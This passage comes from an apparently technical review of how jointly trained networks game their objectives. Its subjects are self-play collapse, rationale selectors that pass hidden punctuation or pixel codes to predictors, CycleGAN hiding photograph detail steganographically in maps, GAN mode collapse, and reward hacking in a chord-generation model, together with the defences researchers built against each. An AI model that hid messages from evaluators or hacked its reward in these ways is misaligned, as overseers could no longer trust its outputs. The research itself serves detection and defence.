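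The experiments by Chauhan and colleagues come closest to a replication. They used the same base model and also asked it to predict the outputs of Python programs, but they trained it on selected correct solutions for three rounds instead of using GRPO. Every version of their loop discarded programs that failed to run, and the source of the answers varied between versions. One test was about rounding. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so it rounds 54.5 to 54, but the base model often answered 55.

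| Source of the training answers | Samples with the rounding mistake, in two runs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61%, 62% |
| Executing the program | 4%, 4% |
| The proposer's stated output, kept only if execution agreed | 16%, 19% |
| The proposer's stated output, unchecked | 67%, 42% |
| Execution, but with no tasks that exposed the mistake | 37%, 56% |

Training worked well whether execution supplied the answers or only filtered them. Training on unchecked answers did no better overall than training without any relevant tasks, even though every program had passed a basic validity check. Such a check may prevent collapse without correcting the solver's mistakes. Chauhan and colleagues didn't test agreement rewards or remove the validity check, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the collapses reported in *Survive or Collapse*.

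They also found an error that neither use of execution could correct. They trained a model to read "at most *n*" as "less than *n*", then had it write task descriptions and programs to carry them out. In all 1,302 tasks they audited, the program contained the same misreading. The programs ran reliably, so they would pass a validity filter, but they gave wrong answers to the questions in the descriptions. Training on those answers never raised the share of correct answers above 3%.

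When the programs instead came from a copy of the model from before the misreading was planted, the share rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. But the correction also led the model to count values above the limit *n* on lists that didn't contain *n*, which it had previously handled well. In one run, this overcounting rose from 7% to 38% of answers, and a test that covered only the original mistake would have missed it. The copy was also an unusually good source of answers, because Chauhan and colleagues knew that it didn't share the error. A developer who brings in a second model usually won't know which mistakes the two have in common.

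## Networks that pass hidden codes to satisfy a shared loss

In self-play with agreement rewards, a solver can score well with wrong answers. Two networks can also exploit their training while giving right answers, if one passes the other a message that the designers need people to understand. Training often scores only the final output, so a private code can do as well as a meaningful message, or better. Researchers have studied this in networks that highlight words in a text and in networks that turn photographs into maps. In both cases, the networks minimise a shared *loss*, a score that training lowers instead of raising.

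### Explaining a prediction by selecting words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a text classifier to show the evidence for its predictions. A *selector* reads a whole beer review and picks out some words, called the *rationale*. A *predictor* sees only those words and predicts the reviewer's rating. Nobody tells the selector which words are good evidence. Both networks minimise

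(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

where a switch is a point at which the text changes from selected to unselected words or back. The two penalties favour short rationales made of whole phrases.

The method often worked. When it predicted ratings for appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance. But the other words can still affect the prediction, even though the predictor never receives them, because the selector processes them too and can encode information about them in its choice of words.

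In the invented reviews below, the honest selector picks a phrase that expresses the opinion, while the coding selector picks a comma if the review is positive and a full stop if it is negative.

| Review | Honest rationale | Coded rationale | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pours a lovely deep amber, with a thick head. | lovely deep amber | , | Positive |
| It looks flat and cloudy, with no head at all. | flat and cloudy | . | Negative |

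Both selectors allow perfect accuracy, but the coded rationale explains nothing. It also has a lower loss, because the penalty meant to make rationales readable is smaller for one symbol than for three words. The exploit is joint because a comma is useless to a predictor that hasn't learned the code. Training on the labels penalizes wrong ratings, but the labels contain no information about which words justify a rating.

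### How a code can start

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this failure *degeneration* and describes a probable case. On reviews of beers' appearance, the selector tended to pick colour words such as "yellow". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a positive review and others a negative one. The pair was 76.4% accurate on held-out reviews, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. Nobody decoded the signal, and some colours may be real evidence about a beer, but the lower accuracy suggests that the selector used them partly as a code.

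*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a code can develop from words that have no connection with the rating. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and every review contains a comma and a full stop. An untrained selector happens to pick the comma in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. A review whose comma is picked is therefore positive with probability 0.6, even though commas are equally common in both kinds. Once the predictor learns this, training pushes the selector to pick the comma in more of the positive reviews, and the 60% can grow toward 100%.

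Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random 10% of each review's words to show how easily it picks up such patterns. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that the fragments contained little sentiment.

However, a random selector can't send a code, and the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised many of the training fragments. The 58% may also be too low, because the full-text predictor wasn't trained on fragments. In a similar task in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a predictor trained on random fragments of the same size reached 65.7%. The experiment shows that a predictor will use accidental patterns, but a code also needs a selector that learns to send them.

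### Checking the words left behind

If the selector sends a code, most of the evidence stays in the text it didn't select. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore adds a third network, the complement predictor, which predicts the label from the unselected words. Let L_p be the predictor's loss, L_c the complement predictor's loss and *h* a chosen margin. The selector pays an extra penalty of

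max(L_p − L_c + *h*, 0)

The penalty is zero only when the prediction loss on the unselected text exceeds the loss on the rationale by at least *h*. In the invented reviews, when the selector passes a code, the unselected text still includes "lovely deep amber", so both losses are low and the selector's penalty is about *h*.

The strongest test used a selector that was given the label a full-text classifier would predict. This makes coding easier, because the selector already has the message it needs to send. On reviews about appearance alone, the predictor was right 87.0% of the time from about eight words, and a separate classifier was right 85.8% of the time from the remaining words. When random words were removed instead, accuracy on the remaining words was 83.1%, so the selector had removed less evidence than random deletion did. With the penalty, the predictor was right 85.3% of the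 time and the separate classifier 73.6%.

Part of the remaining 73.6% may be unavoidable, because a reviewer can express the same opinion several times and the rationale has to be short. The penalty doesn't ensure that the predictor uses the evidence. A selector could include "lovely deep amber" to avoid the penalty and add a comma as the signal the predictor actually uses.

### Partners that lock each other into a poor choice

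A selector and predictor can also settle on poor evidence without passing a hidden code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this *interlocking* and gives an example with two sentences, one more informative than the other. The table shows the loss both networks receive.

| | Predictor trained on the informative sentence | Predictor trained on the other sentence |
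|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the informative sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks the other sentence | 20 | 2 |

If the pair starts with the less informative sentence, its loss is 2. The selector won't switch alone, because the predictor hasn't learned to use the informative sentence and the loss would rise to 10. The predictor won't switch alone either, because the loss would rise to 20. Both pairs on the diagonal are fixed points.

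Shifting the selector gradually toward the informative sentence doesn't help. If the selector picks that sentence with probability π, the average loss is 20 − 19π with the predictor trained on it and 2 + 8π with the other predictor. Even if the better predictor is always used, the loss climbs from 2 at π = 0 to 7.3 at π = 2/3 before it falls to 1 at π = 1. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss is always concave in the selector's probabilities once the predictor has fully adapted, so it can have separate low points at the extremes.

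Broader exploration could help here, as in Claus and Boutilier's game, but not against the punctuation code, because that code has a lower loss than an honest rationale.

Yu and colleagues produced interlocking on purpose by first training a predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which usually describes appearance. They then trained both the selector and the predictor to predict ratings for palate. When the initial training had lasted 20 epochs, the selector picked the opening sentence in every test review, although that sentence held the right evidence in only 0.2% of them. The pair's predictions were still 75.6% accurate, probably because reviewers who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others.

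The experimenters also tried putting a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, chosen to match the rating 80% of the time. The selector again picked the opening sentence in every palate review. This wasn't a code, because the punctuation itself predicted the rating and any predictor could have used it. But the punctuation was weaker evidence of the rating than the sentences about palate.

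Their remedy, A2R, adds a predictor that reads all the sentences, weighted by the selector's probabilities, and trains the selector through it. This predictor can learn from a sentence before the selector chooses it. In the punctuation experiment, A2R reduced the share of palate reviews in which the selector picked the opening sentence from 100% to 29.6%. After 20 epochs of misleading initial training, however, the share was still 97.0%.

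### Testing with a predictor that never met the selector

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) applied an existing method called L2X to images of handwritten digits and let the selector show the predictor only one pixel of each image. The predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits, because the selector had classified each digit itself and encoded its answer in the pixel's position. Each image has 784 pixels, so the position can encode up to 784 messages, and only ten are needed to identify the digit.

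A tighter limit on length doesn't prevent a code. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, a jointly trained pair that is penalized for each feature it shows does best by showing at most one.

Replacing the predictor with a new one trained on the selector's choices would not reveal the problem, because the new predictor would learn the same code. A predictor trained on complete images wouldn't know the code, but it might fail simply because it had never seen an image with most of its pixels hidden.

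Jethani and colleagues instead trained an evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being hidden. Because the hiding was random, the pattern of hidden pixels contained no information about the digit, and the evaluator had no code to learn. It identified only 11.4% of the digits from the pixels L2X selected, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

They also built this kind of decoupling into a new method, REAL-X. Its predictor trains on images with random parts hidden, and its selector trains with that predictor, so the selector's choices never affect what the predictor learns. The table compares REAL-X with three jointly trained methods.

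| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (joint) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE (joint) | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X (joint) | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X (decoupled) | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X is the fairest comparison for REAL-X because both use the same optimisation procedure and length penalty. REAL-X still scored 7.1 points lower with the evaluator than with its own predictor. Since its predictor couldn't have learned a code, the selector had probably adapted to that predictor's particular errors, as a writer can adapt to a frozen judge.

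The evaluator may also make some methods look worse than they are, because it was trained with about half of the pixels visible, not the very few that some methods select. INVASE chose much the same pixels for every digit, so its selection could hardly encode which digit it was. Some of INVASE's large drop may therefore come from the evaluator.

A selector can also use evidence that it leaves out of the explanation. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain, where a blood test for heart injury might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful. A selector could read the blood test and pass on only the more useful image. The predictor could then infer the test result from which image it received, and the explanation would omit the blood test. In artificial data with such a deciding feature, the joint methods included that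 feature in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X included it every time.

Two radiologists ranked the methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays, some showing an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of four, while the joint methods ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. These rankings are stronger evidence than the EVAL-X scores, because REAL-X's predictor and EVAL-X were trained the same way and could share weaknesses.

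### Training an attacker to find the code

Liu and colleagues look for codes during training by adding an *attacker*, a network that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a comma means a positive review, the attacker can pick a comma from a negative one. The predictor then trains to give both labels equal probability on whatever the attacker picks, which makes the comma useless as a signal.

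The attacker may also pick real evidence, because a negative review can contain some praise. Suppose a phrase of praise appears at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. At worst, half of the predictor's training examples with that phrase have a target of 1 and half a target of 0.5. The predictor learns an average of 0.75, so it still treats the phrase as positive.

In all nine beer settings, adding the attacker brought the rationales closer to the words people had marked, and accuracy didn't fall. The hotel review results show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to the quality of the rationales. When predicting service ratings, the basic method was 97.5% accurate, but its rationales scored only 33.5 out of 100 on F1, which measures overlap with the marked words. With the attacker, accuracy was 97.0% and F1 was 47.1.

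The attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the predictor no longer relied on meaningless patterns. But the predictor had trained to be undecided about this attacker's choices, so a newly trained attacker would be a stronger test. The text experiments also used a single random seed.

### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched examples. One network, F, turns an aerial photograph *x* into a map, and another, G, turns a map *y* into a photograph. An adversarial loss makes the outputs look realistic. The two translators also share a *cycle-consistency loss*, which compares each image with its reconstruction after a round trip:

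average of |G(F(*x*)) − *x*| + average of |F(G(*y*)) − *y*|

The designers hoped that requiring G to recover the photograph from the map would ensure that the map showed the right roads and buildings. But one map fits many photographs, which differ in details such as roof colours and the positions of trees. A map without a hidden code doesn't contain enough information for G to recover those details.

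Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. In one case, G correctly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as plain grey. When they increased the map's local contrast, fine texture appeared in areas that had looked blank. F had encoded the photograph's details in the map, and G had learned to decode them. *AI Finds A Way* compares the hidden signal to a full-resolution blueprint.

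Even faint changes can hold a lot of information. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. If F either raised each value by one level out of 256 or left it alone, it could store one bit per value, or about 25 kilobytes in total, which is roughly the size of a compressed photograph.

Chu and colleagues located the signal by altering the maps. Random noise of about three levels out of 256, too faint to see, damaged the reconstruction almost as much as far stronger noise did. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect, so most of the information was in fine detail rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

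They also edited a tree into a photograph at two places and recorded how each edit changed F's map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees, so the hidden changes combined much like separate instructions. The changes didn't always work on a different map, so the code depended partly on the image around it.

G became more sensitive to hidden signals as F learned to encode them. Chu and colleagues could make G produce almost any chosen photograph by adding a faint signal to an unrelated map, and the signal they needed became weaker as training went on. G's sensitivity is also a security risk, because an attacker could control its output with changes that nobody would notice.

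### Removing the hidden signal

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) tried two defences in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*. One adds random noise to each translated image before it is translated back, so faint signals no longer help reconstruction. The other gives a new network the original image and its reconstruction in random order and trains it to tell which is which, while the translators train to fool it. This network penalises reconstructions for differing from real images in ways that pixel comparisons miss, but it doesn't detect the code directly.

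The researchers tested for hidden information using video game street scenes and label maps, in which each type of object has a fixed colour. They replaced every colour in a translated label map with the nearest official one, which removes faint signals but keeps the visible labels. This increased the reconstruction error by 27.4 for ordinary CycleGAN, 9.2 with noise and 11.4 with the extra network. Some information about road markings still got through with the extra network.

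A rival method called UNIT had an increase of only 6.4 on this test, but its label maps were far less accurate than CycleGAN's, so a low figure doesn't mean that a method translates well. Hidden signals also appeared when the task was to replace one animated actor with another in the same pose, even though reconstruction should have been possible without them. Networks can therefore hide information even when the two kinds of image aren't mismatched, though a mismatch makes hiding it more useful.

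The measure of translation quality in the opposite direction, from labels to street scenes, used a separate network called pix2pix to turn the generated scenes back into labels. Pix2pix was trained on correctly matched pairs and, unlike CycleGAN's own return translator, hadn't learned the code. By this measure, too, both defences improved the translations slightly.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes the reason for hiding information. A learned mask separates features that have no counterpart in the other kind of image, such as place names on a map. Those features reach the return translator through a separate channel inside the network, while noise disrupts any signal hidden in the image itself. Chu and colleagues had already suggested an extra image channel for this purpose.

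The separate channel also reduced invented content. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues translated between two types of brain scan. The source scans used for training were all healthy, but 60% of the target scans showed tumours. On healthy test scans, a tumour detector marked 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels in CycleGAN's output as tumour, compared with 1.1 for StegoGAN.

### What the remedies cost

The table gives results with and without each remedy. Both beer experiments selected about 10% of the words.

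| Remedy | Task | Accuracy, without → with | Evidence of honesty, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on unselected text | Beer appearance, selector told the label | 87.1% → 86.2% | Precision of selected words: 68.4% → 85.7% |
| Attacker | Beer appearance | 79.7% → 82.8% | F1: 48.8 → 57.8 |
| Separately trained predictor | Digits, BASE-X → REAL-X | 92.8% → 93.8% | Accuracy with EVAL-X: 56.9% → 86.7% |
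| Noise | Street scenes to labels | 22.6% → 24.0% | Added error after correcting colours: 27.4 → 9.2 |

Accuracy rose in three of the four cases, perhaps because codes and accidental patterns often work less well on new examples than real evidence does. It fell by about one point for the selector that was given the label, because that selector lost an effective code. With the code, its accuracy had been close to the 87.6% of a classifier that read the whole input.

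The drop in accuracy looks larger compared with a model that sees the whole input, which reached 97.8% on digits, four points more than REAL-X. But Jethani and colleagues chose the shortest selections that kept accuracy within 5% of the full model's, so they had accepted most of this drop in advance.

Noise lowers reconstruction quality by design. Bashkirova and colleagues set the noise just high enough to remove details that a translated image shouldn't preserve. They also changed the weights on the reconstruction losses for street scenes, which could explain some of the improvement there. They kept the same weights for aerial photographs and maps, and noise still raised accuracy from 23.3% to 24.2%.

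Noise suits images because the hidden signal is much fainter than the visible content. Text lacks this separation, so noise strong enough to disrupt a comma can also disrupt "lovely". Liu and colleagues compared an earlier method that adds noise to rationales with the basic method. With 10% of the words selected, the noise method's F1 was 7.4 points higher for appearance, but 3.9 points lower for aroma and 12.5 lower for palate. Its accuracy was 1.6 points lower for appearance and 0.7 lower for palate, but 3.2 higher for aroma.

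Restricting an image to a fixed set of colours limits the channel more directly. Bashkirova and colleagues used this only as a test, so their results don't show what drawbacks it would have in training. It also suits label maps better than photographs, which need many colours. StegoGAN avoids that restriction by using a separate channel, and it matched CycleGAN on maps when both kinds of image had the same content. However, its training is more complicated, because developers must tune how readily the mask marks a feature as having no counterpart.

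## Generative adversarial networks and mode collapse

CycleGAN's translators hid information because they shared a reconstruction loss. Their adversarial loss comes from an older design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two learners have opposed goals. A *generator* makes images, and a *discriminator* tries to tell them from real ones. GAN training can cycle without converging, or end with a generator that makes only a few kinds of image.

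### The original objective

In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. The generator G turns random numbers *z* into an image G(*z*). The discriminator D estimates the probability D(*x*) that an image *x* is real. Both train on one quantity:

V = average of log D(*x*) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(*z*))) over generated images

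The discriminator tries to raise V and the generator tries to lower it. If *p*_data(*x*) is how often an image occurs in the real data and *p*_g(*x*) is how often the generator makes it, the best possible discriminator is

D\*(*x*) = *p*_data(*x*) / [*p*_data(*x*) + *p*_g(*x*)]

Against this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions, which is zero only when the two are identical. The generator therefore does best by matching the real distribution exactly, at which point the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input.

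The convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its best response before every generator update and that the generator can represent any distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues instead updated each network once in turn. They warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator could turn many random inputs into the same image. Researchers now call this *mode collapse*. A mode is one kind of example in the data.

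*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the original GAN game as zero-sum, because the generator's cost is the negative of the discriminator's. If the discriminator starts to classify a bad image as real, its loss rises, so its next update tends to correct the mistake. With a shared reward, as in SIA, no update would correct the mistake.

The correction is possible because the discriminator trains on real images, which give it a fixed reference. But the generator learns about those images only through the discriminator, which is still changing.

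### How two clusters produce a cycle

Suppose half of the real images show cats and half show dogs, but 90% of the generator's images show cats. If the discriminator can only tell cats from dogs, it does best by scoring cats at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, and dogs at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. The generator can now score higher by making more dogs.

The generator should stop switching from cats to dogs when it makes equal numbers of each. But the scores stay at 0.36 and 0.83 until the discriminator updates, so every switch still raises the generator's average score. Suppose it overshoots to 90% dogs. When the discriminator updates, the two scores swap, and the generator moves back to cats. At every point it makes too few images of one animal, although it makes plenty of both over the whole cycle.

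Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) give the general reason for mode collapse in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*. Against any fixed discriminator, a generator does best by producing only the image that the discriminator scores highest, so each update is a partial step toward collapse. They trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time.

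People can easily miss mode collapse when they look at samples. A generator that leaves out rare kinds of image can concentrate on common ones, which may make its samples look better. In an experiment by Metz and colleagues, the generator coloured handwritten digits with too little variety, but the lack of variety was almost invisible.

### Why judging images one at a time misses lost variety

Each of a hundred copies of a convincing cat photograph looks real by itself, although no real collection would contain so many copies. A discriminator that receives one image at a time can't compare them.

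The discriminator can still learn that this particular photograph is suspiciously common, since D\* falls as *p*_g rises. But the lower score doesn't teach the generator to vary its images. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, point out that identical images receive identical gradients, so training moves all of them in the same direction. The copies all turn into another image that the discriminator currently rates highly.

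### The simplest case

A GAN can fail to settle even when the real data has no variety to reproduce. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the game to two numbers, *a* and *b*. Every real example is 0, and the generator always outputs *a*. The discriminator gives any number *x* the score *bx*, where a higher score means that *x* looks more like a fake. The only equilibrium is *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every number the same score.

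In the simplest version of the loss, the generator lowers *ab* and the discriminator raises it. If both take a step of size *h* at the same time, the updates are

*a* → *a* − *hb*

*b* → *b* + *ha*

The squared distance from equilibrium after the step is

(*a* − *hb*)² + (*b* + *ha*)² = (1 + *h*²)(*a*² + *b*²)

because the two terms in *hab* cancel. The distance therefore grows at every step, whatever the step size. With *h* = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps the distance itself is √(1.01¹⁰⁰), or about 1.64 times its starting value. The pair completes a circuit about every 63 steps and spirals slowly outward.

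The spiral occurs because the discriminator's slope is steepest when the generator reaches the right answer, 0. The slope then pushes the generator past 0, and the discriminator has to reverse. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't remove it. Mescheder and colleagues found that when the learners take turns, the pair stays in a stable cycle instead of spiralling outward.

A *gradient penalty* damps this motion by charging the discriminator for having a steep slope. In this example the penalty is (γ/2)*b*², and it changes the discriminator's update to

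*b* → *b* + *h*(*a* − γ*b*)

With γ = 1 and *h* = 0.1, the distance falls to about a hundredth of its starting value in 100 steps. Mescheder and colleagues explain the damping through the eigenvalues of the dynamics, which here are −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1). Without a penalty these are purely imaginary, so the pair rotates with no pull toward the centre. Any positive γ gives them a negative real part, so the pair converges if the steps are small enough. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears. A much larger penalty slows convergence because the discriminator becomes too flat to give the generator much gradient.

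For full-sized networks, Mescheder and colleagues penalise the squared gradient of D with respect to the image, either on real images (R₁) or on generated ones (R₂). They prove that, under certain assumptions, training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. Their unpenalised GANs quickly collapsed on large image datasets, while R₁ kept training stable on photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

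### Do the remedies decouple the learners?

Researchers have proposed many other remedies for cycling and collapse. Some partly decouple the learners by making one less sensitive to the other's momentary state. Others make the learners respond to each other more closely or give the discriminator more information.

With *unrolled updates*, Metz and colleagues simulate several future discriminator updates before each generator update and calculate how those would depend on the generator's move. This supplies the indirect term in Garrido-Merchán's leader-follower gradient, a term that ordinary GAN training leaves out. In the example with cats and dogs, the generator would account for the fact that making too many dogs will lower their score.

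With ten simulated updates, the generator covered all eight clusters. In a harder test, each image combined three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. Ten simulated updates raised the number of combinations a small GAN produced from 31 to 327, and with a larger discriminator from 628 to 817. With the larger discriminator, a single simulated update lowered the number from 628 to 524, so simulating too few updates can be worse than simulating none. The computation needed for each training step also rises in proportion to the number of simulated updates.

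Separate learning rates let one network adapt while the other changes slowly. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proves that training converges if the discriminator settles for each fixed generator and its settled state varies smoothly as the generator changes. The paper measures results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares how a pretrained image network represents real and generated images; lower is better. For one type of GAN, separate rates lowered the best FID from 21.4 to 12.5 on photographs of faces, but only from 37.7 to 36.9 on another dataset.

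The experiments support using two learning rates better than they support the explanation for why it helps. Heusel and colleagues describe the discriminator as the fast learner, but in these runs the generator's learning rate was 5 to 50 times higher. They argue that a learning rate doesn't directly show how much one network disturbs the other. Tuning two rates also gives more chances to find a good setting than tuning one.

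Separate learning rates don't help in the two-number game. If the generator's rate is *h*₁ and the discriminator's is *h*₂, the quantity *a*²/*h*₁ + *b*²/*h*₂ grows by a factor of 1 + *h*₁*h*₂ at each step, so the pair still spirals outward. The proof doesn't cover this game because it assumes the discriminator has a settled state, which here exists only when *a* is exactly 0. Mescheder and colleagues confirmed the failure in a simulation.

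*Batch-level discrimination* addresses lost variety directly. Salimans and colleagues gave the discriminator a measure of how close each image was to the others in its batch. A generator that makes only dogs then can't escape by switching to only cats, because both batches look unnatural. In their ablations on small photographs, removing this measure damaged image quality and variety more than removing all the category labels did. *PacGAN* (2017) more simply has the discriminator judge several images together, and proves that this penalises generators with mode collapse. Both methods give the discriminator evidence it previously lacked, but they leave the two learners coupled.

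Training the discriminator on past samples as well as current ones makes it depend less on what the generator is doing now. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look real. They noticed that a discriminator trained only on the latest images stops detecting earlier flaws, which the other network can then reintroduce. They therefore took half of each batch of fakes from a store of older ones. Evolutionary computing uses archives of past opponents for a similar reason.

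Suppose the generator now makes only dogs, but the store contains equal numbers of cats and dogs. Dogs make up 75% of the fakes shown to the discriminator, and its best scores are 0.40 for dogs and 0.67 for cats. Without the store they would be 0.33 and 1. The generator therefore gains much less by switching back to cats, but nothing directly rewards it for making both.

In tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, a gaze estimator trained on the refined pictures was within 7 degrees of the truth for 87.2% of test images, compared with 64.9% for one trained on the unrefined pictures. These figures measure the whole method, so they don't isolate the store's contribution. Salimans and colleagues tested a related idea, a penalty that keeps each network's parameters near their own past average. With this penalty, training reached the equilibrium in small games where ordinary training circled. But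 the penalty couldn't make up for removing the batch-level measurement, so a method that stops cycling doesn't necessarily restore variety.

### Which remedies were needed

Later GANs accumulated many such techniques. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) removed the special features from StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, and looked for the smallest set that still worked. They call the result R3GAN.

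Its loss combines two gradient penalties, R₁ on real images and R₂ on generated ones, with a *paired loss* that depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a generated image and a real one. With the original loss, a single boundary can separate all the real images from all the fakes, and the generator can do well by moving every fake just across it in one place. Comparing fakes with individual real images keeps a boundary near each real image, so the generator can't leave out whole regions of the data.

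The table shows how many of the 1,000 digit combinations a small network produced with each loss.

| Loss | Gradient penalty on | Combinations produced |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | Real and generated images | 1,000 |
| Original | Real and generated images | 693 |
| Paired | Real images only | Training failed |
| Original | Real images only | Training failed |

The penalties stopped training from diverging, but variety needed a different remedy, since a stable GAN with the original loss still missed 307 combinations. The failures with R₁ alone don't contradict Mescheder and colleagues' proof, which covers only training that starts near an equilibrium. Early in training, the generated images are far from the real ones, so a penalty on real images has little effect on the discriminator's slope around the generated ones.

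The counts depend heavily on the networks, so they can be compared only within one experiment. Metz and colleagues found that a reasonably large GAN covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling.

On photographs of faces, removing StyleGAN2's special features raised its FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, but a modern network design then brought it down to 7.05. Much of the old techniques' benefit therefore came from compensating for an outdated network. With full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. R3GAN uses no batch-level measurement, unrolled updates or store of past images. Huang and colleagues found that training often failed with a high learning rate, momentum or normalisation layers, so training without the old tricks still requires several careful choices. They didn't test R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet or on generating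 images from text.

R3GAN shows that a GAN can do without the omitted remedies when its loss already addresses both instability and lost variety, but it doesn't prove that those remedies are useless.

### A discriminator that reduces reward hacking in music

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade et al., 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, uses a discriminator for a different purpose. Its model accompanies a musician live, choosing chords without knowing the melody's next note. The model first learns from written songs and then trains by reinforcement learning. Fixed models score how well the chords fit the melody, and simple rules penalise silence, early endings, invalid output and repetition.

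With these rewards alone, the model learned to repeat a few safe chords that fitted the melody but made dull music. Training already included a penalty for moving too far from a frozen reference model, a common defence against reward hacking, but it didn't prevent the problem.

Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learns to tell the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. The discriminator estimates the probability D(*y*) that a sequence *y* is real, and the model receives an extra reward of −log(1 − D(*y*)). The discriminator gives low scores to repetitive chords, and the fixed models give low scores to realistic chords that ignore the melody.

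To stop the discriminator from getting too far ahead, they first trained it once for every five updates to the chord model. After 200 updates, they trained it only when the extra reward had averaged more than 1 over the last three updates, which corresponds to D of about 0.63. As a result, the discriminator trained only 67 times during 1,000 updates to the chord model, and only 27 of those came after the first 200 updates.

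In the table, harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of sequences contains.

| Chords from | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unfamiliar collection | Diversity, unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on written songs | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
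| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The songs themselves | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored diversity to nearly the level of real songs without reducing harmony. The model trained only on written songs was more varied than the songs themselves but often clashed with the melody, so more diversity isn't always better. Across three training runs, the average Vendi score for diversity on the test songs was 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a much larger difference than the variation between runs. The score isn't a fully independent measure, because it uses part of one of the reward models to compare sequences.

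This discriminator judges one sequence at a time, so it should have the weakness that Salimans and colleagues describe. It probably worked anyway because the model kept repeating the same few chords, which made the collapse visible within a single sequence. A model that played the same varied progression for every melody might have been harder to catch.

The discriminator also failed to stop another exploit. When Wu and colleagues removed all the rule penalties, the model produced sequences that weren't valid chords. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed this. Doubling the weight on the discriminator's reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and didn't increase diversity.

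A test with a second model playing the melody gave a misleading result. That model had trained to adapt to chords, and when it played, the model trained only on written songs scored slightly higher on harmony than the full system (0.650 versus 0.648). With human musicians, the full system scored higher (0.467 versus 0.448). A partner that adapts can therefore hide a learner's weakness in a swap test.

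In the user study, 12 experienced musicians each played with three systems without knowing which was which. On average, they rated the system with the discriminator highest for harmony, speed of adaptation and their sense of control. Its advantage over an earlier reinforcement learning system, ReaLchords, was statistically significant for speed and control but not for harmony. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But ReaLchords had also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for varied output, and the musicians didn't try the version that differed only in lacking a discriminator, so the discriminator may not explain the whole difference.

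### What carries over to a shared reward

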